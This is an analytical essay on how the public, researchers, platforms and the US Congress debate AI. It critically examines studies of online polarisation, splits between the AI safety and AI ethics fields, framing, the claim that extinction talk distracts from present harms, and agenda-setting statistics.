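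The gap between people who follow the news and people who don't may be wider than the gap between the camps. *More platforms, less attention to news?* (Yang and González-Bailón, 2025) tracked the television, web and YouTube use of about 55,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. People who got news on several platforms spent more time on news overall, so extra platforms widened the gap in news use between them and people who had opted out of news. If AI news works the same way, the people already arguing about AI will hear more and more about it, while people whose jobs are at risk may hear nothing from any of the camps. That would leave them out of the deliberation even if the camps overlapped completely.

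### The departures from X

These audience data are from before many users left X (formerly Twitter) for rivals such as Bluesky. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two large election surveys and found that users had dispersed less than the publicity implied. Americans used an average of 2.69 platforms in 2020 and 2.61 in 2024. The surveys' "other" category, which includes Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon, did not grow significantly, although its users moved about 20 percentage points towards the Democrats.

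The partisan makeup of X changed far more among people who post than among users overall. In 2020, Democrats led by roughly 45 points when users were weighted by how often they posted. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead on that measure, a swing of about 50 points, although slightly more of the platform's users were still Democratic voters. Törnberg concludes that many Democrats still visit but have largely stopped posting. A count of shared audiences would not show this change. Those users still see what the other side says but rarely answer it, which is bad for the feedback condition.

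The 2024 survey also came too early to catch much of the movement. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues recorded 13.5 million new Bluesky profiles between December 2024 and May 2025 (*Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, 2025). Scientists were among those who moved. From late 2024, Bluesky users mentioned papers in the journal *Nature* almost as often as X users did, according to *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (2025). It is unclear how many of these scientists kept their X accounts. Researchers who post the same thing on both platforms connect the two audiences, and leaving X for good removes that connection.

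### Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics

The most detailed measurement of a division over AI comes from a study of researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined how often the fields of AI safety and AI ethics work together. AI safety research tries to keep very capable systems under control and prevent catastrophes. AI ethics research deals mainly with present harms such as biased or discriminatory systems.

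Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the others were split almost evenly between the two fields. They labeled authors in the same way, based on their papers. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

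Homophily among these authors was 83.1%. Fewer than one in a hundred random networks was as divided under either kind of null model. Roytburg and Miller call this a structural "schism" and write that more than four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on one side.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's own table, in which 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% join two safety researchers, and the matching figure for ethics is 68.2%. These figures produce the overall 83.1% if every link joins two safety researchers, two ethics researchers or one of each, which suggests that the count has no separate category for mixed authors. But it must include some mixed authors, because about 17% of the links join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and a pure safety author, whose papers are all on safety,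 can never have written one with a pure ethics author. They probably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leans towards. If so, many of the researchers counted in the 83.1% publish on both subjects.

The two fields are still divided on this reading, since 83% of links fall inside a field and random mixing would put only about half there, given the balance between the two sides. But part of the excess comes from the method, which labels authors by their papers, because co-authors always have at least one paper in common. If two people have written two papers each, one of them together, half of each person's record is identical whether or not they prefer colleagues from their own field. The null models cannot correct for this resemblance because shuffling labels or redrawing links removes it from the random networks.

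Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. They took the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and counted how many of these chains run through the best-connected people. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, though the corresponding table counts authors.

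| Share of the shortest safety–ethics chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The middle column undermines most of the argument, because the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled and so mean nothing. Prolific researchers seem to connect any two groups of their colleagues, however the groups are chosen. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1% fell to zero, but it also did so in both kinds of random network.

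The evidence on distance is better. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% in networks with shuffled labels. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are, on average, a little closer to the safety field than to one another. This looks more like one fairly dense field and one scattered field than like two camps.

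Co-authorship is a demanding test of contact between groups. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it measures social and institutional separation and misses influence through reading and citation. It also misses arguments between researchers who would never write a paper together but may answer each other every month in newspapers and before committees. These exchanges matter more for public deliberation than joint papers do. Whether the groups' concerns compete for the public's attention is a separate question.

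### Inside one forum

LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the sort of specialised site that Habermas had in mind. Its members write long posts, often in a vocabulary that outsiders would struggle to follow, and many expect advanced AI to endanger humanity. Researchers classified 884 of its posts on AI risk from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They found two kinds, "abstract" posts about a future superintelligence that pursues its own goals and "tangible" posts about people who misuse existing systems, for example to write malicious software.

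It is unclear how separate the two groups are, because estimates of their overlap vary widely. In an early comparison of two clusters of posts and comments, one for each concern, the overlap in authors was only 3.8%, which suggested two communities. The researchers changed their minds after classifying the full set, because 94% of authors then appeared in both categories. But that figure fell to 2.3% when they kept only the most clear-cut posts. Neither the 94% nor the 2.3% is very reliable. The forum's authors had written about two posts each on average, so an overlap of 94% is hardly possible unless a single post can count as both kinds. Once the doubtful posts are removed, many authors have only one post left and cannot appear in both categories. The safer conclusion is that many individual posts mix the two concerns, which also explains why human readers often disagreed about how to classify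 them.

The change over time is better evidence of how isolated the forum was. By the simplest count, tangible posts rose from 28.5% of the total in the year before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% in the year after. A forum that set its own agenda without editors and used its own jargon still turned towards an event that was widely discussed elsewhere. These data contain no evidence that newspapers led it there. ChatGPT, which millions of people could try for themselves, may have served as a common source for a while.

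### Five worldviews on Twitter

In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) looked more broadly at people who argue about AI professionally or obsessively. Brooks began with about 50 Twitter accounts he considered serious about AI, added accounts they followed, and ranked the growing network by a measure of authority. He left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He then used a language model to summarise the views of roughly the top 740 accounts, based on about 400,000 tweets, and grouped the summaries into five worldviews.

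The first group expects very capable AI within a decade and wants strong institutions and safety tests to manage it. The second thinks superintelligence will kill everyone by default and wants an international halt. The third wants to reach general AI quickly by building ever larger systems. The fourth regards openly available models as the best protection against concentrated power. The fifth doubts that current methods will lead to general intelligence and would rather talk about the harm AI already does.

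The five camps are defined by opinion, and Brooks did not measure how often their members reply to one another. All five appeared in one network of people who follow each other, directly or through a few intermediaries, so they can hardly be isolated in Habermas's original sense. They resemble the closed groups of his 2022 essay only if they read each other without considering what the others say, which the map does not show.

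Brooks built the network by searching outwards from 50 AI specialists, a method that will mainly find other AI specialists. The illustrator's fellow artists, the parent's message group and the resident's neighbours would not appear, because few of the seed accounts follow them and most of their posts are about other subjects. Missing the most isolated groups would make the groups look less separate than they are. The cut-off at 300,000 followers would have the opposite effect, because it removed the accounts most likely to reach several groups at once.

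Brooks also collected the websites that people linked to most often on Twitter, LessWrong, the newsletter platform Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good by the most efficient means. No national newspaper is among the top 30. This would be striking evidence against Habermas if the list had not been restricted to sites specifically about AI, which rules most newspapers out from the start. (The restriction was loose, since the statistics site Our World in Data and the economics blog Marginal Revolution both made the list.)

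The sites on the list are more troubling for the first of the four conditions, independent media. At least seven of the 30 addresses belong to AI companies, with OpenAI's site first, Hugging Face's second and Anthropic's third. People with very different worldviews apparently look at the same pages, but many of those pages come from the companies they are arguing about. However, someone who links to a company's technical report may go on to attack it.

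### Bluesky compared with Truth Social

Dupuis looked at people outside these specialist circles, using Bluesky as a stand-in for the American left and Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, for the right. Dupuis started with about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts that contained AI-related keywords. OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted roughly 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each platform. Dupuis then found 30 subjects that users of both platforms discussed, and GPT-5 listed 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement within them.

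Bluesky and Truth Social users both distrusted technology billionaires, feared AI surveillance and worried about fake content. They disagreed over Trump's AI policy and over whether AI is as capable as its makers claim. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and mocked warnings about superintelligence, which some Truth Social users took seriously.

The counts of 107 and 102 don't work as a score, because the points repeat one another and, as Brooks and Dupuis warn, GPT-5 sometimes cited a sarcastic post as evidence for the opposite of what its author meant. The comparison also covers only subjects that Dupuis selected because both sides discussed them. Those subjects contained 3,460 posts, or about 17% of the 20,000 that GPT-5 had read. Some of the remaining posts may have been hard to group, but each platform could also have a great deal of talk about AI that has no counterpart on the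 other.

The main finding on sentiment is even weaker. Brooks and Dupuis wrote that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader, Jonny Spicer, pointed out that their graph showed 64% of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative. It also showed a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social than on Bluesky. Dupuis replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory" and that the Truth Social data were poor, but maintained that there was hardly any enthusiasm for AI on Bluesky.

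Even if the agreements are real, they do not show that the groups have been in contact. Two groups can fear surveillance for years, in nearly the same words, without either knowing that the other does. A legislator could build a majority on that shared fear without either group having to weigh the other's reasons.

### Who reposts whom on Bluesky

Salloum and colleagues measured contact directly, but only on Bluesky. They collected nearly all activity there over about five months, picked ten political topics from the English-language posts, and linked users who had reposted one another on each topic. The AI network had 169,919 users and 407,215 links.

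AI stood somewhat apart from the other topics. For each pair of topics, Salloum and colleagues divided the number of users active in both by the number active in either. The Trump administration, Elon Musk and the war in Ukraine all scored above 0.30 with one another, while AI scored below 0.2 with every topic. Differences in the number of users explain part of this gap. Almost a million users discussed the Trump administration, so AI could have scored no more than 0.17 with that topic even if everyone who discussed AI had also discussed it. But size cannot explain AI's low overlap with the Los Angeles wildfires, which drew about as many users, and in this case the pattern looks like an issue public.

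Within the AI network, a language model classified 72% of users as neutral, 27% as belonging to one side and 2% to the other. The AEI between the two sides was 0.59, well below the 0.95 for Israel and Palestine. The model's labels are unreliable because it often classified bare headlines as neutral and had trouble with sarcasm. This may partly explain why AI opinion on Bluesky looks much milder here than it did to Dupuis.

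Salloum and colleagues then used an algorithm to group users only by who reposted whom, not by their opinions. It found two groups, with an average AEI of 0.94, the highest of the ten topics. Some of that separation comes from the method, because the algorithm searches for clusters with few links between them. But it can also return a single group, as it did for the proposed ban on TikTok.

Most users in both AI groups were neutral, 93% in one and at least 70% in the other. The two groups discussed the same technology on the same platform and hardly ever shared each other's posts, but they were not obviously on opposite sides. They may have been interested in different parts of the subject, or they may just have followed different people.

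## What the groups disagree about, and whether one worry crowds out another

Groups that rarely repost one another may still be arguing about the same thing, or each may mean something different by "the problem with AI". A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem. People who see AI as a race with China see delay as the problem, while those who see it as a threat to workers are concerned with layoffs. Both groups could read the same bill on AI audits and judge it by unrelated standards.

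Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for such frames in 371,312 newspaper articles and almost 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They used software to group words that occur in similar contexts, then labeled each group. They labeled one Twitter group, which included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out", "Existential Risk", a term that in the AI debate mostly means the risk of human extinction. These groups show which subjects come up but not what people think of them. To find that out, Anthis and colleagues interviewed people who work in AI, holding 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

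### Three debates about AI

One debate is about how to build AI. Engineers can write rules for a system to follow or let it learn from large amounts of data. Learning has dominated for over a decade, so people now argue mainly about how far to push it. Many interviewees thought ever larger models were inevitable, while Diana, a manager trained in older methods, complained that nobody could evaluate them scientifically. This matters for regulation because if abilities emerge from training without being planned, a regulator can't learn what a model can do by reading its design and has to test it.

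Interviewees also disagreed about whether an AI system is a tool or something closer to a coworker. Sergio dismissed "coworker" as marketing, but Raymond was ready to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity". If an AI agent is only a tool, the person who gave it the order seems responsible for the result. That would help developers in the dispute over who pays when an agent breaks into someone's computers. Paul, who had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation, said the committee broke up without agreeing on any standard, and that members were frustrated because they couldn't make the AI itself a moral agent.

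The moral debate is mostly about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rarely both. Others avoided the subject. Sergio said he would "switch off completely" when he heard words like "catastrophic", so he would miss the reasons behind a warning phrased that way.

All the interviewees were AI professionals whom the first author found through LinkedIn events. Interviews with illustrators might have produced a fourth debate, about who owns the work used to train models. The large collection of texts doesn't make up for the narrow choice of interviewees, because Anthis and colleagues did not count how many articles or tweets supported each side.

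### Three camps, and people who fit none of them

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the debate about AI risk into three camps and analyses one text from each. The extinction-risk text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that an AI far more capable than humans would probably pursue goals of its own and wipe humanity out. The institute wants governments to agree on an international "off switch". The accelerationist text is a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who claims that more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulation as an obstacle to progress. The critical text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with the inequality that AI already reinforces. It wants affected communities to help design research and to be free to refuse a technology altogether.

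These camps disagree about both what will happen and who is entitled to decide. The first trusts governments acting together, the accelerationists trust entrepreneurs and markets, and the critics trust the people who bear the harm. Even if all three accepted the same forecast, they might still dispute whether a decision was legitimate.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp treats the future as fixed unless everyone adopts its remedy. That would leave little to deliberate about, since any compromise would look like defeat. But they studied manifestos, which people write to rally supporters, and members of the same camp may be more flexible when negotiating policy. Their account of the critical camp also seems inconsistent, because they describe it as favouring regulation and having influenced the EU's AI Act, yet suggest that it considers governance futile.

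An older account of the disagreement has only two sides. It became popular largely because of an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and it drew over 30,000 signatures. Researchers who study the present harms of AI objected that it concentrated on speculative dangers and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

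Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call the division between "Ethics" and "Alignment" a false binary. They list questions on which a person's answer to one need not predict their answer to another, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly available models are dangerous, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. They also point to groups that belong to neither side, including security professionals and open-source developers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither hopes and fears about AI's distant future nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what people in the global South face.

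The split in co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers suggests that the binary is partly true. Bristow and colleagues themselves identify a disagreement that underlies many of the others. People on the Alignment side generally think that developers will eventually be able to build systems nobody can control, while those on the Ethics side consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two sides also weigh people's interests differently. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas Ethics researchers give priority to those worst off now. Better evidence about AI could therefore narrow the first disagreement without affecting the second.

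### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* quotes it. Many critics of the extinction-risk camp make the same complaint. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected versions of it from the media and restated them as a formal argument:

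1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Politicians concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.
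3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from dealing with the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They note that executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also reject the second premise's assumption that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another.

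Parts of this reply are weaker than they look. Anthis and colleagues describe how the warning "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become an advertisement when people drop the second half. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. One anecdote can't explain $25.2 billion, but it shows how fear might encourage investment. Newsom's veto doesn't do much to answer the critics either, because they object to how legislators spend their time, and legislators spent time on the bill he vetoed.

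Swoboda and colleagues add that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations in the field have held up or grown since talk of extinction became common. Critics could answer that both would have grown faster without it. No one can observe that alternative, but critics who claim that a distraction has occurred need some evidence of it, and Swoboda and colleagues found very little. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.)

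A reader of the *Nature* editorial might reasonably suppose that frightening stories about extinction make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. This version of the claim is much easier to test than the four effects in the argument, none of which concerns what ordinary people worry about.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether one worry crowds out the other. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

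Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about immediate harms, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style.

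Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The number in brackets is a P-value, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi ran many tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that an effect is more than chance.

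| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01), first experiment | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01), first experiment | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (0.37), second experiment | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (0.051), second experiment | +0.11 (0.67) |

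If extinction stories crowded out other worries, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction but not with one as large as 0.42. However, the third experiment included no British participants, so Hoes and Gilardi never repeated the British half of the second.

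Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with. In every group of the third experiment, they considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to cause it, but they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

However, the headlines were a weak intervention. When participants in the third experiment rated AI's capability of causing existential harm on a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, the headlines' effect was no longer significant after adjustment. Five short texts that barely increase the fear of extinction are unlikely to displace other fears, but years of such coverage might.

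A more basic problem is that survey participants don't have to choose between worries. A participant can give bias and extinction nine points each, but an editor has one front page, a foundation has one annual budget, and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days. The critics' complaint is largely about these resources, and ratings cannot show how institutions divide them. Hoes was careful about this in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

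### Which worries move people to act

Campaigners need to know which worry would make someone sign a petition, which is harder to answer than whether people can hold two worries at once. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. According to the abstract, extinction came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

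This method forces a choice, which the Zurich experiments did not, so it comes closer to the competition that critics worry about. But it measures only relative appeal, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would persuade people to write to their representative. The test also didn't require anyone to write. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which won the test, might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

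Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy. They write as members of the AI safety community, and two of them belong to the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their background makes their result on extinction somewhat more credible, because the result counts against the message that first motivated them. It also gives them a reason to favour the strategy they draw from that result, which is to campaign on jobs and children to win rules that would also guard against catastrophe.

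The strategy reverses the distraction argument, since people who fear extinction would be directing attention to present harms. It could still damage deliberation. If campaigners want a law mainly because of the risk of extinction but talk to parents only about chatbots, parents can't weigh that reason. Trippenbach and colleagues have at least published the plan, so anyone can object to it.

They also found a hint that one worry can draw attention to another. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, but rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time. This is the opposite of what the distraction argument would lead us to expect, though search data are volatile and this was a single event.

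### Whether separate worries can support one demand

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that separate concerns about AI will merge into one policy agenda, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security did under the name "the environment". They expect anger about chatbots and suicide to produce demands for testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. The same measures could help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that legislators might instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do little about other risks.

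The groups could support the same policies for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called "incompletely theorized agreements" in 1995. Bristow and colleagues report that Ethics and Alignment researchers already support many of the same policies and have cooperated on, for example, open letters on restricting deepfakes and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI. Utah's HB 286 likewise put child protection and developers' safety plans in one bill.

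Such an agreement has limits. Accelerationists would oppose most of these measures whatever the reason for them. The other groups could all demand audits and still disagree about what auditors should look for. Testing whether a model discriminates against job applicants takes different skills from testing whether it could escape its developer's control. Swoboda and colleagues reject the distraction argument but accept that there may be some such trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data might reduce discrimination but not the risk of extinction.

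The groups also disagree about which models to cover. Newsom objected that the bill he vetoed focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would also leave out a small model that screens job applicants.

On this evidence, most people don't see the concerns as competing, and people with different concerns can all demand that someone outside the companies be allowed to inspect AI models. But the concerns do compete once a legislature has to decide which models the inspectors examine and which harms they test for.

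## How attention moves from online debate to lawmakers

Legislators have to notice the harms an AI system might cause before they can decide which ones an inspector should test for. Political scientists study this step by counting how often different groups mention a subject, and when. The idea of agenda-setting goes back to Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who argued in 1972 that newspapers influence what people think about more than what they think. Newer studies of social media can likewise show that legislators began to talk about AI after other people did, but not that the legislators came to agree with anyone.

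### How to test who leads

Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, ran such a test on the US Congress of 2013 and 2014. They collected 651,116 tweets by members of Congress and about 45 million by other users, including party supporters, people who follow major news outlets, and a random sample of Americans on Twitter. They added tweets from 36 media outlets to account for news coverage. They used software to sort the tweets by topic and kept 46 political issues, such as gun violence and student debt. They then calculated the share of attention each group gave each issue each day.

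The next step is to fit a vector autoregression, which is a set of equations that forecast each group's attention from the recent past of every group. With two groups and a memory of one day, the equation for Congress would be:

Cₜ = a + b·Cₜ₋₁ + c·Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Cₜ is the number of posts about AI by members of Congress on day t, and Cₜ₋₁ and Pₜ₋₁ are the numbers by Congress and the public on the day before. The constant a helps set the usual level. The coefficient b measures how Congress's posts on one day relate to its posts on the next, since busy days tend to follow one another. The coefficient c measures how much the public's posts from the day before add to the forecast, and eₜ is the part the equation doesn't predict. A matching equation forecasts the public's posts from the same two past numbers. Barberá and colleagues used seven days of past values for every group, in case some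 reactions took longer than a day.

The public "leads" Congress if including the public's past posts improves forecasts of Congress's posts. Economists call this Granger causality. To estimate the size of the effect, researchers add a sudden rise in public posts to the fitted equations and track how the forecasts change. Suppose each extra public post predicts 0.02 extra posts from Congress the next day, and each extra post from Congress predicts another 0.5 the day after. If the public makes a hundred extra posts on Monday and then returns to normal, the equation predicts two extra posts from Congress on Tuesday, one on Wednesday, and half a post on Thursday, with a total of about four once later days are included.

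Barberá and colleagues found that legislators followed the attention of their own party's supporters most closely. When Democratic supporters gave an issue ten percentage points more of their attention for one day, Democrats in Congress gave it a total of about three points more over the next 15 days. The same increase among a random sample of users predicted a rise of about two points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans. Even these figures overstate how much legislators follow the general public, which gives politics so little attention that ten-point increases are rare.

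### Why leading is weaker than causing

An invented example shows how the test can mislead. An AI company releases new models on days 2 and 5. People post about each release the same day, but legislators' statements come out a day later because their press offices need the extra day to approve them.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by the public | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
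| Posts by Congress | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

From day 2 onwards, Congress's number is a tenth of the public's number from the day before. The equation fits exactly with a and b at zero and c at 0.1, so in the equation's terms the public leads Congress. But no legislator in this example has read any public posts. Legislators were reacting to the releases and would have posted just as much if the public had said nothing.

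The order of posts can also mislead when people anticipate an event. If a committee announces a hearing a week ahead, campaigners may post about it before the committee's members do, even though the committee started the discussion. Researchers can add more series to the equations, as Barberá and colleagues did with the media, but they can never be sure they have included everything that influenced both groups. Barberá and colleagues therefore call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

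Sometimes the test doesn't give a clear order. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) applied it to Twitter posts by British members of parliament (MPs) and journalists. One group clearly led only on COVID, where journalists' posts forecast those of MPs. On Ukraine, journalists' posts forecast MPs' posts at every delay from one to seven days, but MPs' posts also forecast journalists' posts at delays of six and seven days. Brexit and the cost of living also showed influence in both directions.

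### AI on Twitter and in Congress, 2017–2019

The political scientist Daniel Schiff applied this approach to AI. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Only 291 members of Congress tweeted about AI in those three years, and they posted so rarely that Schiff counted by week instead of by day.

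Schiff used keywords to detect three frames: innovation (words such as "growth", "startup" and "productivity"), ethics (such as "bias", "privacy" and "safe") and competition (such as "China", "arms race" and "military"). A message could belong to several frames or to none. The innovation frame appeared in 19% of the public's tweets, 28% of Congress's and 90% of the newspaper's articles. The corresponding figures were 5%, 28% and 68% for ethics, and 4%, 13% and 69% for competition. Articles are much longer than tweets, so they are more likely to contain a keyword.

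The main analysis is simpler than a vector autoregression. It estimates how many more messages one group sent in weeks when another group sent more than usual, after allowing for trends and momentum. The table shows the change in the first group's messages associated with a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series varies) in the second group's. Percentages are relative to the average week, and P-values are in brackets.

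| Frame | Congress, when the public tweets more | Congress, when the *Times* publishes more | The public, when Congress tweets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | +1.49 tweets, 22.4% (0.003) | +0.87, 13.1% (0.024) | +753, 2.4% (0.002) |
| Innovation | +0.46, 20.2% (0.015) | +0.41, 18.0% (0.012) | +136, 1.7% (0.042) |
| Ethics | +0.26, 13.1% (0.149) | +0.27, 13.6% (0.079) | +60, 2.8% (0.161) |
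| Competition | +0.03, 3.7% (0.733) | +0.03, 3.7% (0.736) | +17, 1.4% (0.694) |

Schiff concludes that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. The effects are small, at one or two extra tweets a week from all of Congress, and may be smaller in percentage terms than the table suggests. Schiff gives Congress's average as 6.66 AI tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets in three years is about 9.4 a week, which would lower the 22% to 16%.

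A second analysis used a vector autoregression with two weeks of past values for all three groups. The public's posts accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the *Times* for 4–5%. The other groups accounted for only 1–2% of the variation in the public's posts or the newspaper's coverage. The pattern by frame was the same as before.

### Whether the public moved first

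The table shows that public and congressional attention move together, but not which one leads. Schiff reads it as showing that the public influences Congress, because Congress's response to the public is 22.4% and the public's response to Congress is only 2.4%. But both series come from the same week, so the regression measures a correlation, which is the same in both directions. The P-values are also nearly the same, at 0.003 one way and 0.002 the other. The percentages differ largely because Congress's weekly count is very small and varies widely relative to its average, while the public's count of about 31,000 is much steadier. The same analysis would have produced a similar contrast if Congress had been leading the public.

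Evidence about the direction of influence therefore has to come from the delays between the series, and it is weak. When Schiff related Congress's tweets only to public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects were not significant. Further tests also pointed to a connection within the same week. The vector autoregression suggests that the public leads, but its results depend partly on how the method attributes changes that several groups share within a week. The usual approach attributes them to whichever group the researcher lists first.

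The safest conclusion is that members of Congress and people who used #AI tended to talk about AI in the same weeks. They might have influenced each other within days, or both might have been reacting to a product launch or a news story. Daily counts could help separate these possibilities, but members of Congress posted too little about AI in those years for daily counts to be useful.

Schiff also checked the result by modelling each member of Congress separately. The 42 members who tweeted about AI at least ten times appeared especially responsive, posting a combined 5.45 extra tweets a week when public posting rose. This is hard to reconcile with the 1.10 extra tweets that the same kind of model estimated for all of Congress, which includes those 42 members.

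### Whether Congress ignored ethics

Schiff did not detect an effect for ethics, but also did not show that it was smaller than the effect for innovation. The estimated effects are 0.26 tweets for ethics and 0.46 for innovation, and the P-values imply that each estimate could easily be off by about 0.2, so the difference could well be chance. The finding on ethics attracts attention because it suggests that legislators listen when people talk about growth and stop listening when they talk about harm, but the estimates don't establish this.

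The keyword list may also have weakened the ethics result, because missed tweets make a real connection harder to see. When Schiff checked a sample by hand, the list had caught only 70% of the public's ethics tweets, compared with 95% of its innovation tweets. The list also counted words for unemployment and displaced workers as ethics, so a tweet saying AI would make illustrators unemployed fell under ethics. The "economic" messages that Congress seemed to follow were therefore mostly about investment and growth.

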